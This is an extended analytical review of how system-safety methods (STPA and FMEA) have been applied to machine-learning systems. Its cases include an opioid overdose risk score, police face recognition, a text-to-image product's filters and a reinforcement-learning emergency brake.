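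| Requirement | The software must separate veterinary prescriptions, and the doctor must check the entries behind a high score before changing treatment | Before release, the developers must test whether use of the score reduces overdoses |

The scenario with the dogs is based on a Michigan patient whose case WIRED reported. In July 2020 a hospital stopped her opioids and discharged her in pain after a staff member mentioned the high scores in her chart. Two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. She came to suspect that her scores were high because her two dogs' opioids and sedatives were registered under her name. Appriss said that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score, but Jatho and colleagues list them among the data that the software receives.

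In *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* (2023), another patient told KFF Health News that a nurse practitioner at an Indiana hospital denied her opioids in August 2022 because her Narx Score was so high. The Narx Score is one of NarxCare's simple scores, so a high score can lead to untreated pain without machine learning. The same requirement for doctors would therefore apply to both kinds of score.

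### Drug diversion and overdoses

Much of the pressure to adopt risk scores came from the rise in overdose deaths, but the main conclusion of Jatho and colleagues, which concerns the second column of the table, was that the model was designed to reduce drug diversion. Diversion means the illegal sale or abuse of prescription drugs, or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. Reducing diversion serves the programme's purpose only if it leads to fewer deaths.

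The control structure suggests how the risk score could put patients in more danger. The software tracks doctors as well as patients, including how much opioid each doctor prescribes and the average score of the doctor's patients. A doctor who crosses a threshold can receive a warning letter, and in some states the programme may alert law enforcement. The easiest way for doctors to improve their figures is to stop treating patients with high scores. Those patients are still in pain and may turn to illegal drugs of unknown strength.

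National figures fit this account but are weak evidence for it. According to WIRED, the amount of opioids prescribed fell by 60 per cent between 2011 and 2020, while the overdose death rate at least doubled. Illegally made fentanyl spread during the same period and could explain much of the increase. Jatho and colleagues say only that the statistics do not refute their hypothesis. The article also cites research finding that the risk of dying from an overdose nearly tripled among patients whose long-term prescriptions ended without effective alternative care. This is more direct evidence, though doctors may be more likely to cut off patients who are already at higher risk.

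Others had already described both the mismatch and the danger. In the WIRED article, published more than a year before the first STPA study, doctors spoke of frightened prescribers, abandoned patients and the turn to illegal supplies. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) credits the economist Angela Kilby with the argument that predictive models of opioid use do not align with the goal of improving care, and the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva with a warning about harm to patients with complex pain, disabilities or poor insurance.

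In their first paper, Jatho and colleagues call the mismatch an "early discovery". In the follow-up, they acknowledge that it was already known, but write that STPA let them identify it immediately and then work out its consequences, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial effort to find it.

It is hard to give this claim much weight because the team had read Kilby's work, used it to reconstruct how the score operates, and deliberately chosen a system with known social and ethical risks. A fair test would need a team that had not seen the earlier research. Still, STPA makes analysts ask at the outset what a system is for, and the control structure connects a developer's choice of objective to a doctor's reasons for refusing a patient.

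### What the public documents got wrong

The finding may also be wrong about the best-known score. In September 2023, after both papers had appeared, Bamboo Health released a technical description of NarxCare. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*, summarise how the company trained the Overdose Risk Score. It compared more than 5,000 accidental overdose deaths confirmed by autopsy with 500,000 patients who had received controlled drugs and had not died of an overdose. The score was therefore trained to predict overdose death rather than diversion.

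The team's own material hinted at this, as the follow-up mentions that state manuals describe the key variables as "predictive of unintentional overdose death". The inputs may explain the confusion, because they include the number of doctors and pharmacies a patient has used, which an investigator looking for diversion would also count.

The argument about doctors still holds, because it depends on how the authorities judge doctors, not on what the model predicts. Even a perfect prediction of who will die from an overdose would not show whether refusing a prescription makes that death less likely.

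Public descriptions of the data also conflict. Appriss's *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019) mentions insurance claims, health records and criminal justice data as possible inputs. The company later told WIRED that no state had chosen to add such data and that the scores used only state prescription registries, some of which contain drug convictions. Jatho and colleagues list diagnoses and arrest history among the inputs, but end the list with a question mark. If the company's account to WIRED is right, any scenario based on a patient's diagnoses describes a score that no state was using.

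The vendor could have settled these points for the team. Bamboo Health now describes the Overdose Risk Score as a logistic regression with ten inputs, which multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A model this small is much easier to understand than a neural network that processes camera images, because anyone with the weights can see which input raised a patient's score. Commercial secrecy was the main obstacle to STPA's fourth step here.

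### Doctors and patients who react to the score

Doctors and patients, unlike an emergency brake, may behave differently because someone is measuring them. Jatho and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If authorities watch a doctor's average patient score, the average soon reflects which patients the doctor has turned away as well as how carefully the doctor prescribes.

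Patients' data can change too. A patient who has been refused may try another doctor and another pharmacy, and both can raise the score that led to the refusal. The patient then looks even more like a drug seeker to the next doctor. Appriss told WIRED that its algorithm focuses on rapid changes and gives less weight to prescriptions that have long been stable. This should help a patient with a steady prescription, but probably not one who has just lost a doctor.

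Jatho and colleagues suggest also analysing each loop in the opposite direction, with the doctor as the controller and the score as the controlled process. An unsafe control action might then be a doctor dropping a patient to lower an average. This seems a sensible extension, but neither paper includes a table of such actions.

The existing safeguard is mostly a warning, repeated several times in Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), that doctors and pharmacists should not use the information as the sole reason for giving or refusing medication. In STPA terms this warning is a command, and a command needs feedback to show whether anyone follows it. A clinical evaluation could have measured how doctors use the Overdose Risk Score and what happens to their patients, but McElfresh and colleagues found none. They also found that the vendor's user guides recommend specific actions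 for different score ranges, although the vendor says in its marketing that the score should not be a basis for clinical decisions.

Such an evaluation is possible, because researchers have tested a comparable tool, the Veterans Health Administration's STORM, in randomised studies that measured health outcomes.

### How often the scores are wrong

In the follow-up, Jatho and colleagues take their error rates from Kilby, who studied models built from the same kinds of data and inputs as the commercial scores. Among the 1 per cent of patients with the highest scores, 11 per cent needed the intervention. These patients made up 37 per cent of all those who needed it.

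Out of 100,000 patients, the model would flag 1,000, correctly in 110 cases and wrongly in 890. If those 110 are 37 per cent of all true cases, there are about 297 in total, so the model would miss about 187.

These figures look bad partly because the condition is rare. Kilby told Northeastern University, in *Say Hello to Your Addiction Risk Score*, that the task was like looking for a needle in a haystack. A random group of 1,000 patients would contain about three true cases, and the model found 37 times as many. Even a perfect model would flag 703 people wrongly if it had to flag 1,000, because there are only 297 true cases.

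A separate model for Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had similar results. In *Using machine learning to predict risk of incident opioid use disorder*, 8.4 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk group developed the disorder within 12 months, and they accounted for 32.8 per cent of all cases. A wider group, about a tenth of the patients, included 69 per cent of all cases, but only 3.4 per cent of the people in it developed the disorder. The model still did better than Medicare's existing warning signs, which flagged nearly twice as many people as were in the highest-risk group but identified fewer cases.

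Scores in everyday use may do worse. Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports on the first outside evaluation of a score from the health-records company Epic. The evaluation covered 704,764 patients. More than 2,000 of them overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder, and the score had flagged only 185 of those.

Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score from the published description. Between 1 and 32 per cent of the patients their models flagged were true cases, compared with the 75 per cent the vendor reports. However, they had to predict different outcomes from the vendor's, such as whether a patient received medication for addiction, so the gap does not prove that the vendor's figure is wrong.

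Whether 890 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the doctor responds to a high score by talking with the patient or offering naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, most of the 890 lose very little. If the doctor stops the prescription, many of them may lose treatment they need. A control structure shows this difference, which can't be seen from an error rate alone. But the team could not have found the error rate through STPA, so they needed Kilby's measurements to see how often the hazard would arise.

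### Police face recognition

Police face recognition software compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with a database of known faces and returns the closest candidates. Jatho and colleagues report that more than 3,200 state and local agencies were using the technology by 2016. The FBI received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019, or about 9,000 a month. Some agencies have a trained team to check the candidates, while in others an investigator with little or no training works alone.

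The team for this case had four machine learning researchers and an STPA expert, and four of these five people had already analysed the opioid score. It did not include a police officer, a defence lawyer or the sociologist, although the paper says the sociologist's involvement "paid dividends" in both analyses. The team had no access to the version that police use, so it relied on patents, company descriptions, legal requirements, government testimony and public technical documentation.

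The analysts separated losses to society, such as a loss of justice, from losses to individuals, such as a missed job after a wrongful arrest. They identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. All 32 actions are decisions made while building or maintaining the software. The control structure also covers the software's use, but they did not analyse the decisions of investigators and judges in the same way.

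The paper's main example is a wrongful arrest. The software returns a candidate who looks like the suspect but is innocent, and a witness unaware of the error confirms the match. The police use the confirmed match as probable cause, the legal basis for an arrest warrant, and arrest the wrong person.

An appendix traces the arrest to an unsafe control action in development. The developers left social and ethical effects out of their definition of success, so they did not measure the harm of a false accusation. The investigator therefore received too little information about the software's weaknesses and trusted the result too much. The paper looks unfinished, because this chain appears only as rough notes and a later appendix still contains the template's placeholder text.

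Jatho and colleagues write that STPA yields such scenarios "mechanically, without the need for unstructured reflection". That seems too strong, since they also say these problems are well known, and an analyst who knows about wrongful arrests will easily find a path to one. The chain also skips over the witness, whose confirmation is much weaker evidence than it appears. The software selected the candidate for looking like the person in the photograph, so a witness who sees the same resemblance adds little evidence. Analyzing the operational side might have produced a requirement that police find evidence unrelated to the suspect's appearance before seeking a warrant.

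The paper also shows how a small error rate can affect many people. If police ran a 99.9 per cent accurate system once on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them. Error rates can differ widely between demographic groups even when accuracy is above 99 per cent for all of them. If accuracy were 99.1 per cent for one group and 99.9 per cent for another, errors would be nine times as common in the first.

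The FBI's 9,000 requests a month are a more realistic basis, because police do not normally search for every adult in a city. At the same accuracy, they would produce about nine misidentifications a month. But this assumes that the right person is in the database, and one of the team's 21 hazards is that the perpetrator is missing from it. In that case every candidate the software returns is innocent, however accurate it is in tests where the right face is always present. If the perpetrator were missing in one search in ten, about 900 searches a month could return only innocent people.

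## A text-to-image product

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and FMEA side by side to a text-to-image product, in which a user types a description and a model generates matching pictures. The researchers, from McGill University and Google Research, consulted both users and developers before the analysis, whereas the teams that studied the opioid score and police face recognition did not include anyone who used the software at work. STPA and FMEA come from fields where the main danger is physical, and the researchers wanted to know whether the methods would also identify social and ethical risks without modification. The study followed interviews with practitioners that Rismani, Shelby and colleagues reported in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022).

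The team ran three 90-minute workshops with 15 professional artists who already used text-to-image models, including filmmakers, curators and digital artists. It also held eight one-hour interviews with researchers, software engineers and managers who had developed, evaluated or released them. The interviewees were told not to reveal anything confidential, and companies had published little about how they prepare their training data, so the team took the data preparation steps from the published data card for Parti, a Google image model.

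Rismani led the analysis and spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each of three stages, or 60 to 72 hours in all. Three co-authors commented on drafts. This is a small effort for the field. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites an earlier STPA pilot at Google, on service reliability, that took two engineers five months of part-time work. Rismani and colleagues call their results a proof of concept.

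| Stage | Hazards | Controllers | Unsafe control actions (STPA) | Failure modes (FMEA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | The training set contains low-quality image–text pairs, contains harmful content, or lacks diversity | Responsible machine learning team, product team, automated data filter | 22 | 22 |
| Joining the image model to its filters | The image does not match the prompt, no image appears, or the image is unsafe | Responsible machine learning team, product team, prompt filter, image model, output filter | 16 | 14 |
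| Use by a filmmaker | The filmmaker cannot make a video, cannot meet the client's requirements, or spreads false and harmful information | Client, filmmaker, viewer, image product, finished video | 9 | 11 |

Both columns of counts add up to 47, but the totals are weak evidence of which method finds more. The team did not try to make the lists complete, and the length of each list depends on how many control actions or process steps the team chose to examine.

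### Preparing the training data

This stage starts once a company has chosen its source data and ends with a set of captioned images ready for training. In between, filters remove sensitive records, sexual images, text associated with sexual content, and captions that are not in English, do not fit their image, or are mostly numbers.

For STPA, the team first turned what artists and developers had said they valued into six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility (who can use the product), efficiency, quality and reputation. The team then linked each hazard to the losses it could cause.

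| Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
| H1: the training set contains low-quality image–text pairs | Creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation |
| H2: the training set contains harmful content | Accessibility, quality, reputation |
| H3: the training set is not diverse | Diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation |

The list of losses omits privacy, artists' lost income, and harm to people who appear in images, although the team discusses sexual images made without consent as a possible result of poor filtering. These omissions are serious because STPA works from the losses down. In this analysis, a leaked private photograph matters mainly because it damages someone's reputation.

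The links also depend on judgement. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) returns to the same case with nearly the same hazards, but it links harmful content to a loss of diversity and no longer to a loss of quality.

The responsible machine learning team is at the top of the control structure. It decides what makes a good training set and identifies the main ethical and legal considerations. It sends the product team requirements for filtering and for the properties of the finished dataset. The product team then designs new filters and selects their thresholds, which determine how readily a filter rejects an item. The analysis covers these four control actions and excludes two others that concern the collection of source data. The diagram omits lawyers, although the interviews had identified them as key stakeholders who supply privacy and copyright requirements.

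One of the 22 unsafe control actions is that the responsible machine learning team provides the filtering requirements too late. The analysis links this to all three hazards. For example, a product team with a launch date but no requirements might filter the data with the settings from its last product and train the model. If a requirement to remove some category of image then arrives, the model has already learned from those images, and the product team would have to retrain it to comply.

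The 2023 paper does not give loss scenarios, but *From Silos to Systems* does. In one, the responsible machine learning team has too many reviews at once and misses the deadline, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. In another, the product team withholds information about who will use the product until late in the process, so the machine learning team can only write generic requirements. In a third, the company has no policy for setting requirements, so people improvise.

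Neither paper states the safety requirements that should come next. One obvious requirement is that the product team must not start filtering until it has requirements written for this product. Enforcing this would require someone with the authority to delay a launch, and the control structure includes no such person. The responsible machine learning team is above the product team in the structure, but in the first scenario the product team carries on without them. A manager who sets both teams' deadlines probably belongs at the top of the diagram.

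The other unsafe control actions are hard to judge because the paper's tables show only two of the 22. An appendix table captioned as the full list for data processing instead repeats eight rows from the next stage, and the table for that stage includes only those same eight of its 16. Only the filmmaker's nine unsafe control actions appear in full.

The FMEA for this stage treated the six filters as steps in a process and examined how each could fail. It identified 22 failures: six in which a filter catches too little, six in which it catches too much, six in which it does not work at all, and four in which it does something unintended. Twelve had clear social or ethical implications, and the other ten concerned image quality and how well images match their text.

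Three of the failures appear with their scores, all for the filter that removes sensitive data:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensitive data is removed | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Some sensitive data gets through | 9 | 7 | 5 | 315 |
| Harmless data is removed too | 8 | 7 | 2 | 112 |

The paper leaves the severity of the second failure blank, but the total implies 9. The ranking is useful in that it puts a half-working filter first, because that failure is more likely and harder to notice than a missing filter. But the worst outcome has the lowest number, below that of a training set that is merely too small.

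### A language filter that removes new words

Both methods revealed a fault that the team had not seen widely discussed. A filter meant to remove non-English captions may also remove English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. If the filter does not recognise a slang word for a style of dress, it discards photographs captioned with that word, and the model has fewer chances to learn its meaning. Rismani and colleagues note that new words often come from historically marginalised groups, so artists from those groups could find the product less useful than others do.

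The account is plausible, but the team did not run a filter on any captions to see how often this happens. The closest later evidence is for a broader effect. *No Filter*, by Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, found that keeping only English image–text pairs disadvantages poorer communities and harms a model's cultural understanding. They studied models that relate images to text rather than generate images. Their result suggests that the language filter can cause harm even when it identifies English correctly.

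STPA can account for that kind of problem because it treats giving a command as potentially unsafe in itself. In an FMEA, an analyst starts with the function "filter for non-English data" and looks for ways it might fail, so they are less likely to ask whether the function is a good idea. The follow-up's summary of the 22 unsafe control actions mentions an over-reliance on English-language content. However, one of the two unsafe control actions included in the 2023 paper is a non-English filter that removes a large part of the data, and the team linked it only to low quality, though it could presumably also make the dataset less diverse.

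### Joining the image model to its filters

A text-to-image product usually contains several models. In the version that Rismani and colleagues analysed, one classifier checks the user's prompt for sexual content, the image model generates pictures, and another classifier checks the pictures before the user sees them. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) also gives input and output filters as examples of the moderation that responsible deployment requires.

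The responsible machine learning team now designs the two filters and sets their thresholds, while the product team adjusts the image model. The 16 unsafe control actions include technical mistakes and delays. Unsafe images may reach users if new prompt filters are not ready for the launch, but users get no image if the new filters block most of what they want to type. As with the emergency brake, reducing one hazard can increase another.

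Some of the artists would have cared a lot about the second hazard. *Generative AI in Creative Practice*, by Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh, describes a workshop with 15 artists where participants talked about engineers damaging the models by trying to eliminate glitches. A stricter filter may not be an improvement for an artist who likes the glitches.

The most useful finding at this stage is that the diagram has no arrow from the output filter to the product team, so the team does not see what the filter blocks. Suppose the team retrains the model to draw human bodies more accurately, and the model begins to produce nudity in response to innocent prompts. The filter blocks those pictures and the users receive nothing. The product team looks at the model's raw output, sees better drawings and concludes that the change worked. Each part does its job, but the team's process model is wrong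 because the feedback it needs goes elsewhere.

The missing arrow is a good example of what a control structure is for, but Rismani and colleagues call this structure a potential configuration and do not show that any particular company has the gap. A developer could check its own arrangements for the same gap in an afternoon.

In the FMEA, the team divided the product into its three models and found 14 failure modes. One was that images might take too long to appear. Another was that a prompt filter might miss Arabic typed in Latin letters, which the team scored at 294. A filter that had not kept up with new offensive words also scored 294, and one that rejected harmless prompts scored 245.

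### A filmmaker using the product

For the last stage, the team imagined a filmmaker who uses the product to make a storyboard, a series of sketches that shows a client how a video will look. The STPA of this stage covers three control actions: the client gives the filmmaker requirements, the filmmaker enters prompts, and the finished video conveys a message to the viewer.

Three of the nine unsafe control actions belong to the client, whose requirements may be unclear, too restrictive or late. Four belong to the filmmaker. The product may block the prompts, the prompts may produce dull images or have their words in the wrong order, or the filmmaker may give up after a few bad results. The last two concern the video, which may have an unclear call to action or one that spreads misinformation.

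STPA's vocabulary fits this stage less well. A finished video is an odd sort of controller because it does not receive feedback or adjust its message. Clients and artists also partly negotiate with each other, and in their follow-up Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing everything as control and feedback leaves out collaboration and social influence. The links to hazards are also hard to follow because the table has a column for a fourth hazard that the text never defines.

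The FMEA divided the filmmaker's work into seven steps, from thinking up ideas to revising the storyboard, but examined only the three in which the filmmaker enters prompts, the product generates images and the filmmaker chooses among them. It found 11 failure modes. In one, the filmmaker cannot write prompts in their native language. In another, the filmmaker picks an image that could harm a particular audience, though Rismani and colleagues point out that this may not be a failure, since some art is meant to provoke.

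### How different the two methods were

According to Rismani and colleagues, both methods exposed problems with the design of filters, but STPA also showed how requirements can be miscommunicated between teams. They suggest that such faults rarely appear in the literature because companies keep their internal processes confidential. The late requirements and missing feedback support their claim about STPA and are the study's best evidence for using it on a product of this kind.

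The gap between the methods is narrower than it looks, though. In the FMEA table, the failure to remove any sensitive data is put down to nobody having required a filter for it. An analyst who asked why nobody had would soon be discussing the responsible machine learning team. The printed FMEA rows for the prompt filter all rely on user feedback to reveal a fault, and the team gave them a poor detection score of 7 out of 10. Someone trying to lower that score might well suggest showing the product team what the filters block.

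Part of the difference also comes from which steps the team included in each FMEA. The FMEA of the filmmaker's work left out the steps that involve the client, so it could not identify delays by the client. If the FMEA of data preparation had included "send the filtering requirements" as a step, sending them too late would have been an obvious failure. STPA gives analysts a reason to include that step, because drawing the control structure requires deciding who tells the product team what to filter.

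One person also led both analyses, using the same workshops and interviews. Ideas from one analysis could easily have influenced the other, so the two lists may overlap more than they would have with separate teams. A fairer comparison would give each method to different analysts, then ask people who had built such a product which findings were real.

The team found FMEA especially thorough for examining a process step by step, and thinks the people who run the process could do it themselves. STPA needs someone who can see across teams, and it should start earlier because interactions between parts of a system are often harder to change than a single component. The team did not favor either method overall. By 2024, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon were describing STPA as the more structured way to find sources of harm, but their two additional case studies used only STPA and so added no new comparison.

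The study shows that people can use unmodified safety methods to write down social and ethical risks, but it is less clear that the methods found those risks. In the second workshop, a researcher presented a taxonomy of social harms from technology and asked the artists which ones they expected from text-to-image models. The analysts drew on those discussions and on a review of known harms, and Shelby and Rismani had both worked on the taxonomy. Once "loss of diversity" is on the list of losses, a hazard about diversity follows almost automatically. The FMEA had no such list and still produced twelve failures with social implications, which suggests that many of the findings came from the analysts' knowledge.

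The claims of novelty need similar caution. The team compared its findings with published work and marked some as new to its knowledge. One of these, presented at the filmmaker's stage as undiscussed, is that a product may be unable to depict certain cultural concepts. But at the previous stage, the team had said that recent papers covered many failures of this kind.

### The image model as a closed box

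Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attempt a full analysis and looked at only one case. Four of them had used FMEA and STPA in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The developers and artists supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. The researchers also warn that a list of things that have not happened yet is hard to validate.

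The largest limit is that nobody analysed the inside of the image model. The team found it difficult to divide the model into components or draw it as a control structure, and left this for later research. Part of the reason, according to developers in the follow-up, is that they could make decisions about data, metrics and filters but had little insight into or control over what the model had learned. In STPA, a system's boundary encloses things that someone can control, so *From Silos to Systems* draws it around the work of building and using the model.

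The study would have been almost impossible without this choice. The team had no confidential details of any model, but it didn't need them, because late requirements cause problems whether the product uses Parti or a competing model. The analysis could also begin before the model existed, when the plan was still easy to change. Another company could reuse much of the analysis after replacing one model with another, as long as the teams and filters stayed the same.

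But the choice also means that the team examined no control actions by the image model. The second-stage diagram includes the model as a controller, yet the six actions analysed at that stage are all things people do to the model and its filters. Zimmermann's analysis of openpilot has the same gap. In both cases, an analyst can say who should have noticed a bad output and what they could have done about it, but not why the model produced it.

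OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image model. Models trained on the filtered data sometimes generated more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data. A filter can have this effect even when it works as its designers intended. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of images of men and women, and the filter removes 5 per cent of the images of men and 20 per cent of the images of women, the share of women falls from 50 to about 46 per cent.

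In the terms of the McGill and Google study, this is an unsafe choice of filter threshold that leads to H3, a dataset lacking diversity. The STPA would give a team good reason to look for such an effect, but OpenAI had to train models on both datasets and compare their pictures to learn that the people disappearing were women. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company made the broad filters less selective for the next version and added narrower ones for particular kinds of content, such as graphic sexualisation. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

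## Adding data, training and network layers to the control structure

OpenAI's filter reduced the share of women in the training data before anyone typed a prompt. An STPA of the finished product could have listed the skewed pictures as a hazard, but its control structure would have left out the people who set the filter. Nearly all the studies that Qi and colleagues surveyed had this limit, because they modelled only the system in operation. An analyst can usually trace a bad command in conventional software to a faulty rule, but in a trained network can trace it only as far as the weights. The explanation for those weights is in the data, the training settings or the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to improve.

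By early 2023, two groups had extended the control structure to cover development. Jatho and colleagues added the development team. Qi and colleagues' DeepSTPA method added the stages of development and the layers of the network. Adding the layers was new, but adding the developers departed little from STAMP, since Leveson's 2004 paper already paired a control structure for developing a system with one for operating it.

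### The development team as a controller

Jatho and colleagues model the development team as a controller and each phase of development as a controlled process. The team's decisions are the control actions, and measurements of the model's performance are the feedback. The opioid study covered one phase, in which developers define the problem and choose the data. For face recognition, Jatho and colleagues covered that phase and two more, one for modelling decisions and one for deployment and audit. Dividing development into phases kept the decisions in each control loop few enough for people from different disciplines to follow.

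The fourth type of unsafe control action, a command that stops too soon or goes on too long, did not suit these decisions. A driver can hold a brake for too long, but the choice of a dataset has no duration. The team therefore asked whether there was too much or too little of something, such as too many input variables. In the Handbook's scheme, a wrong amount falls under the second type, as weak braking does, so in principle the change covers nothing new, but an analyst with a separate column for quantity is less likely to forget it. The drawback is that some development work does have a duration, such as monitoring a product after release, which a company may stop too soon.

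In the opioid study, the team also found the question about timing "not useful" for development. That conclusion was premature, because the tables for face recognition include timing errors such as defining the problem only after building the model, and becoming selective about data too late, when illegally obtained photographs may already be in the training set.

The table gives four of the decisions from the face recognition study.

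| Phase | Decision | How it can be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and data | Define social and ethical measures of success | The developers define none, or too few |
| Modelling | Choose the model's complexity | Too low, and the model cannot tell similar faces apart; too high, and it fits the training photographs but does worse on new ones |
| Deployment and audit | Update the photo database | Too rarely, and the photographs go stale as people age; too often, and there are more chances for mislabelled or tampered photographs to get in |
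| Deployment and audit | Set the thresholds for alerts | Too low, and staff tire of the alarms; too high, and nobody acts when the risk passes its limit |

The first row is the decision behind the wrongful arrest in the paper's main example. It also affects the last phase, where auditors monitor the same measures after release. If the developers never chose a measure for false accusations, the auditors have nothing to monitor, and a rise in false matches for one group could go unnoticed for years. A suitable requirement, which people can write and check without understanding the network, might be that the developers set a maximum false-match rate for each demographic group before they choose the data, and that the auditors keep measuring the rate.

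The diagram shows the development team as a single box, which is crude because the most useful faults in the text-to-image study arose between teams, when one sent its requirements late or never saw what another team's filter blocked. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis team can spend considerable time on competing levels of abstraction and can struggle to decide what should count as a controller.

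### DeepSTPA on a learned brake

Qi and colleagues divide development into data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Their diagram shows these stages from left to right, and an analyst who finds a fault in operation can follow the arrows back to the stage where it began. A second dimension shows the network's layers in their own boxes.

Their worked example is an emergency brake controlled by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent comes from *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017). Every tenth of a second, it receives the car's speed and the relative position of a pedestrian, and chooses no braking or weak, medium or strong braking. A neural network gives each choice a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward that follows from it, and the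 agent takes the choice with the highest value.

DeepSTPA keeps the four types of unsafe control action but divides the second, a command that is dangerous when given, into wrong, invalid, incomplete and perturbed commands. Qi and colleagues describe five unsafe control actions for the brake. The right-hand column compares these with Chae and colleagues' system.

| Unsafe control action in DeepSTPA | In the actual brake |
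|---|---|
| UCA-1: the reward function is incomplete | The reward covers early braking and collisions, but not traffic behind the car |
| UCA-2: a hyperparameter is wrong | Possible, but it depends on which one and in which direction |
| UCA-3: the agent does not give the correct action signal | The car does not brake for a pedestrian who is crossing |
| UCA-4: the kernel or stride in a convolutional layer is too large | Impossible, because the network has no convolutional layer |
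| UCA-5: the estimated highest Q-value differs from the true one | Possible, but harmless unless it changes the choice |

For UCA-1, Qi and colleagues explain that developers may neglect secondary goals, but they do not name one. The real reward function makes the idea more concrete. With the weights that Chae and colleagues chose, the reward at each step is

*r* = −(0.001*d*² + 0.1)Δ*v* − (0.01*v*² + 100)*c*

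where *d* is the distance to the pedestrian in metres, Δ*v* is the speed lost in that step, *v* is the car's speed in metres per second, and *c* is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The first part discourages early braking. Slowing by 1 metre per second costs 2.6 points at a distance of 50 metres and 0.2 points at 10 metres. The second part penalises collisions, and Chae and colleagues made it depend on speed so that the agent would still slow down when it could not avoid one.

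Speed changes the penalty very little, though. The penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 102.25 points at 15 metres per second and 100.25 points at 5 metres per second, although the faster car has nine times the kinetic energy. An analyst could reasonably call the reward incomplete. The small difference may not have mattered much here, because in simulated tests the agent braked fully in the collisions it could not avoid.

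The reward also has no term for a vehicle close behind, the danger in hazard H-2 of the earlier brake example. A full entry might read: "The developers specify a reward with no penalty for braking hard in front of a following vehicle, when the car will drive in traffic." This includes a controller, an action and a context, as the Handbook requires. "Incomplete reward function design" gives only the action. The DeepSTPA case also goes from losses to unsafe control actions without stating any hazards.

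UCA-2 has the same problem. A hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training, and "wrong" could mean almost anything. One example is the discount factor, which determines how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. This agent makes ten decisions a second, so a collision three seconds away is 30 decisions ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would count about 74 per cent of the penalty for that collision (0.99³⁰). With 0.9 it would count about 4 per cent and have little reason to start braking. An analyst would find this problem more quickly using the too-low and too-high columns that Jatho and colleagues use than by working from the word "wrong".

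### Requirements the brake had already met

Qi and colleagues give causes and requirements only for UCA-5. The causes are poor generalisation to new situations, uncertainty about when to try new actions, a need for too many training examples, and rewards that arrive too seldom. They derive four requirements:

- R1: use data augmentation, which adds varied examples to the training data.
- R2: balance exploration with exploitation, for example by sometimes taking a random action and otherwise the one that looks best.
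- R3: use experience replay, which stores past experiences and trains on them again.
- R4: use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide the agent.

This is standard advice for reinforcement learning, and it includes no test for whether a developer has done enough. R2 also needs a warning that an agent should take random actions only in training, because a car that explored on the road would sometimes brake, or fail to brake, at random.

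R3 is the most informative requirement because Chae and colleagues already used experience replay. Their agent stored 10,000 past steps and trained on 32 of them at a time, but so few of the stored steps involved a collision that the agent had little chance to learn to avoid one. They added a "trauma memory" of 1,000 steps from collisions and drew ten of these for every round of training. The agent's performance then settled after about 2,000 simulated encounters, while without the trauma memory it kept fluctuating. A developer could therefore satisfy R3 and still have an agent that had not learned to brake reliably. A better requirement would set a minimum number of collision steps for every round of training.

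### Whether a layer is a controller

In the guideline that accompanies *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues say a controller needs a goal, actions it can take, information about the process it controls, and a model of how that process works. The braking agent has all of these: a reward to maximise, four levels of braking, measurements of distance and speed, and a learned estimate of what each choice will lead to.

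A single layer has none of them. It multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up, usually applies a simple function and passes on the results. It has no alternatives to choose from, and in this network it receives nothing back from the next layer while the car is driving. Error signals do travel backwards through the layers during training, but the training program uses them to change the weights, which makes the program the controller of the layers. The guideline also distinguishes control actions from ordinary inputs and outputs, which do not constrain the recipient. The numbers one layer passes to the next look like an ordinary output. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* lists people, teams, computer programs and agents built on language models as controllers, all of which can give a command in some recognisable sense.

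UCA-4 treats a network layer as a controller. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, across an image, and the stride is the number of pixels it moves each time. If a kernel three pixels wide moves 16 pixels at a time, it skips 13 of every 16 columns and could miss a distant pedestrian. The claim that a large kernel also extracts less information is doubtful, since a large kernel with its outer weights set to zero is equivalent to a small one. But a developer chooses the stride, so the controller is the development team, and the unsafe control action is choosing a stride too large for the objects the network has to detect. The diagram by Jatho and colleagues already has a place for that decision.

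UCA-5 belongs in STPA's fourth step, because it is a possible reason for the wrong braking command in UCA-3. It is also unsafe only in some cases. Suppose the true values are −2 for strong braking and −6 for no braking. If the network underestimates both by 3, it still chooses to brake. If it estimates −5 for strong braking and −4 for no braking, the car does not brake. The error matters only if it changes the order of the choices, and an engineer has to test the network to find out whether it does.

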